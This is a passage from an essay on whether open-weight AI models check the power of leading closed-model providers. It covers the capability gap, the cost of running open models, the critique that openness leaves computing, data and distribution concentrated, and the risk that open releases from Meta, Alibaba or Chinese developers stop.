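Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the most capable open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The gap was 8 points on its combined index of capability, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure may be more reliable, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen.

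A model from last winter can answer a question about conscription well, but people choose an assistant for everything they do with it. Someone who relies on ChatGPT to write software would have to accept worse software to get fairer answers about politics from an open model. Interconnects argues that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

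Running the alternative also costs money. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to work at full capacity. A small organisation can rent instead. Alderson counts dozens of companies that host open models, generally for less than a tenth of what the leading closed models cost. A rival with some income can therefore afford the computing. Reaching users is harder, because many never change the assistant that came with their phone.

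Companies that build on models can leave a dominant provider much more easily than the public can. A newspaper that dislikes a rented model's political answers can switch to an open model, and the threat of switching gives it some bargaining power. The freedom to leave protects these companies better than it protects their readers, who benefit only if the company objects to the same slant they would.

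### Computing power, data and distribution

Widder, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, doubt that the freedom to copy models threatens the largest companies. They grant that open models can offer transparency and let people reuse and extend them. But building and running a model at scale also takes computing power, data, human labour and software tools. A few large companies control much of this and have the best access to customers. They conclude that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI, and that talk of openness can even help the companies that already hold that power. They note that big technology firms have often turned open-source software to their own advantage, as Google did with Chromium.

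Defenders of open release can accept most of this, as Kapoor and colleagues do for computing and chips. Their argument is about who decides how a model behaves, and the owner of a data centre doesn't usually decide how its customers' models answer questions about conscription. A newspaper that rents servers from Amazon still writes its own system prompt, and it can move its files to another host if Amazon objects.

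The theory of media capture supports a second reply. In Besley and Prat's model, any fall in the cost of entry allows more outlets to operate, even if the other costs remain. Free weights remove one of the largest costs of offering an assistant. The low prices of open models also suggest that leading developers can't charge whatever they like.

The critique is much stronger on distribution. A rival restrains a provider only if users can reach it, and having a model's weights doesn't give a rival a way to reach them. The critique also applies to data, because copying a model doesn't let anyone see or replace the data it was trained on. Openness by itself therefore leaves the leading companies' influence over the public largely intact, as Widder, West and Whittaker argue, though it does give others some control over the answers people get.

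### Whether developers will keep releasing models

As Commey notes, nobody can recall a model that has been downloaded. But downloaded models go out of date, so the restraint on leading providers depends on new open releases, which companies are free to stop making.

Some developers have already begun to hold back their newer models. Meta, whose Llama models did much to start the open-weight movement, hasn't released the weights of its newer Muse Spark models, according to Alderson. Alibaba increasingly offers its models first, or only, as a paid service. A developer whose free models have already attracted a large following has less to gain from giving away its best one.

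Licences have generally become stricter too, though DeepSeek's became more permissive. Products that use Kimi K2.6 must prominently display its name if they have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. This condition might help the public, since users of the largest products would know whose model they were reading.

Most of the best open models come from China, whose government could stop the releases. Webster argues that the government hasn't decided whether to do so. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for openness and, in the same speech, for "security and controllability". Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban, because officials already monitor the Chinese internet closely and the models have some political discipline built into their weights. Webster thinks a more likely reason is the models' growing usefulness for cyberattacks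 on Chinese interests.

American chip controls could also slow the supply of open models by leaving Chinese companies with less computing power for training. But the controls give those companies a reason to publish their models. Webster notes that with limited access to chips, they struggle to serve all their users while training the next model, and publishing the weights lets others run the model for those users.

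If the releases stopped and closed models kept improving at the same pace, a four-month gap would grow to sixteen months after a year. Other developers might narrow it. Google and OpenAI have released open models, though Alderson ranks these somewhat behind the Chinese ones. Training a new model on a closed model's answers could also help, but Alderson points out that this still requires a strong base model.

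Old models would lose value faster for some purposes than for others. A newspaper's old copy of an open model could still explain the arguments about conscription, but the newspaper would struggle to keep readers who wanted an assistant that could match the newest closed model at doing their taxes or planning a holiday.
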